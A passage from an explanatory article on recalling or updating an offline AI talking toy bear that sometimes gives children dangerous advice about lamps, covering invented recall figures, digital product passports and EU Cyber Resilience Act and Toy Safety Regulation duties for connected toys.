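A recall is an attempt to get toys back from their owners. The company could ask parents to post the bears back so that it can replace the chip and return them, or it could offer a refund. It can also tell parents to take out the batteries, which removes the danger at once. Each of these works only if the message reaches the parents and they act on it.

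Suppose 20,000 of the bears are still in use. The shops can contact 70% of the owners, and half of those owners follow the recall instructions. That silences 7,000 bears, so 13,000 can still talk. If each of these has ten conversations a week and one conversation in 5,000 produces the advice about the lamp, children will hear it about 26 times a week after the recall.

If the bear had Wi-Fi and 90% of those in use installed a corrected model within a month, two thousand bears would still have the fault, and children would hear the advice about four times a week. These figures are invented, and a real recall could do better or worse. But a recall depends on thousands of parents to act. Some will have to take a favourite bear away from a small child, and others bought theirs second-hand and will never get the recall notice.

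A data socket would help more than its simplicity suggests, because parents could install the new model at home while the child slept. They would still need to hear about the problem, but more of them would probably install an update than post the bear to a warehouse.

Toys first sold under the new Regulation will carry a code that leads to an online record called a digital product passport. The record must stay available for ten years, even if the company goes bankrupt, and must link to the EU's site for reporting dangerous products. A parent can therefore scan the code to report an offline toy whose maker no longer exists, but the passport can't alert parents who never scan it to a problem.

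### The price of a connection

Adding Wi-Fi would let the company fix most of the bears, but it would also bring many of the duties and dangers that the offline design avoided. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an internet-connected toy that talks counts as an "important" product, and its manufacturer needs an outside assessment unless it has followed approved standards or certification schemes. According to the Toy Safety Regulation, separate rules on radio equipment also require privacy and fraud protections.

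These duties address dangers such as an attacker getting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates, which the Act gives as an example of a severe incident. In a talking toy bear, that code could turn on a microphone in a child's bedroom.

The duties also give a company a reason to leave out the connection. Without one, it probably has no support period to honour and no vulnerabilities to report under the Act, but it also has no cheap way to correct the toy. Toy law and the liability rules give it a reason to include one, because collecting 20,000 bears by post costs far more than publishing a file. That reason is weakest for a small company that expects to close before anyone complains.

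A toymaker can reduce the conflict by limiting the connection. The bear could connect only when a parent plugs in a cable, accept only files the manufacturer has signed, and send only its version number, so the child's conversations would stay inside the bear. The Cyber Resilience Act would still apply, because its scope depends on whether there is a data connection, not on how much data passes through it. But a stranger would have much less to attack, and a bear that never connects to the internet should avoid the stricter class.

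The company also needs to plan for replacing the model before it sells the first bear. Under the Toy Safety Regulation, a digital change is "substantial" if the manufacturer had not planned it and it creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse. A new model could do either by accident. For example, a model trained not to recommend putting blankets over lamps may give more dangerous advice about candles. The company should therefore test the new file as thoroughly as the first before asking parents to install it by cable.
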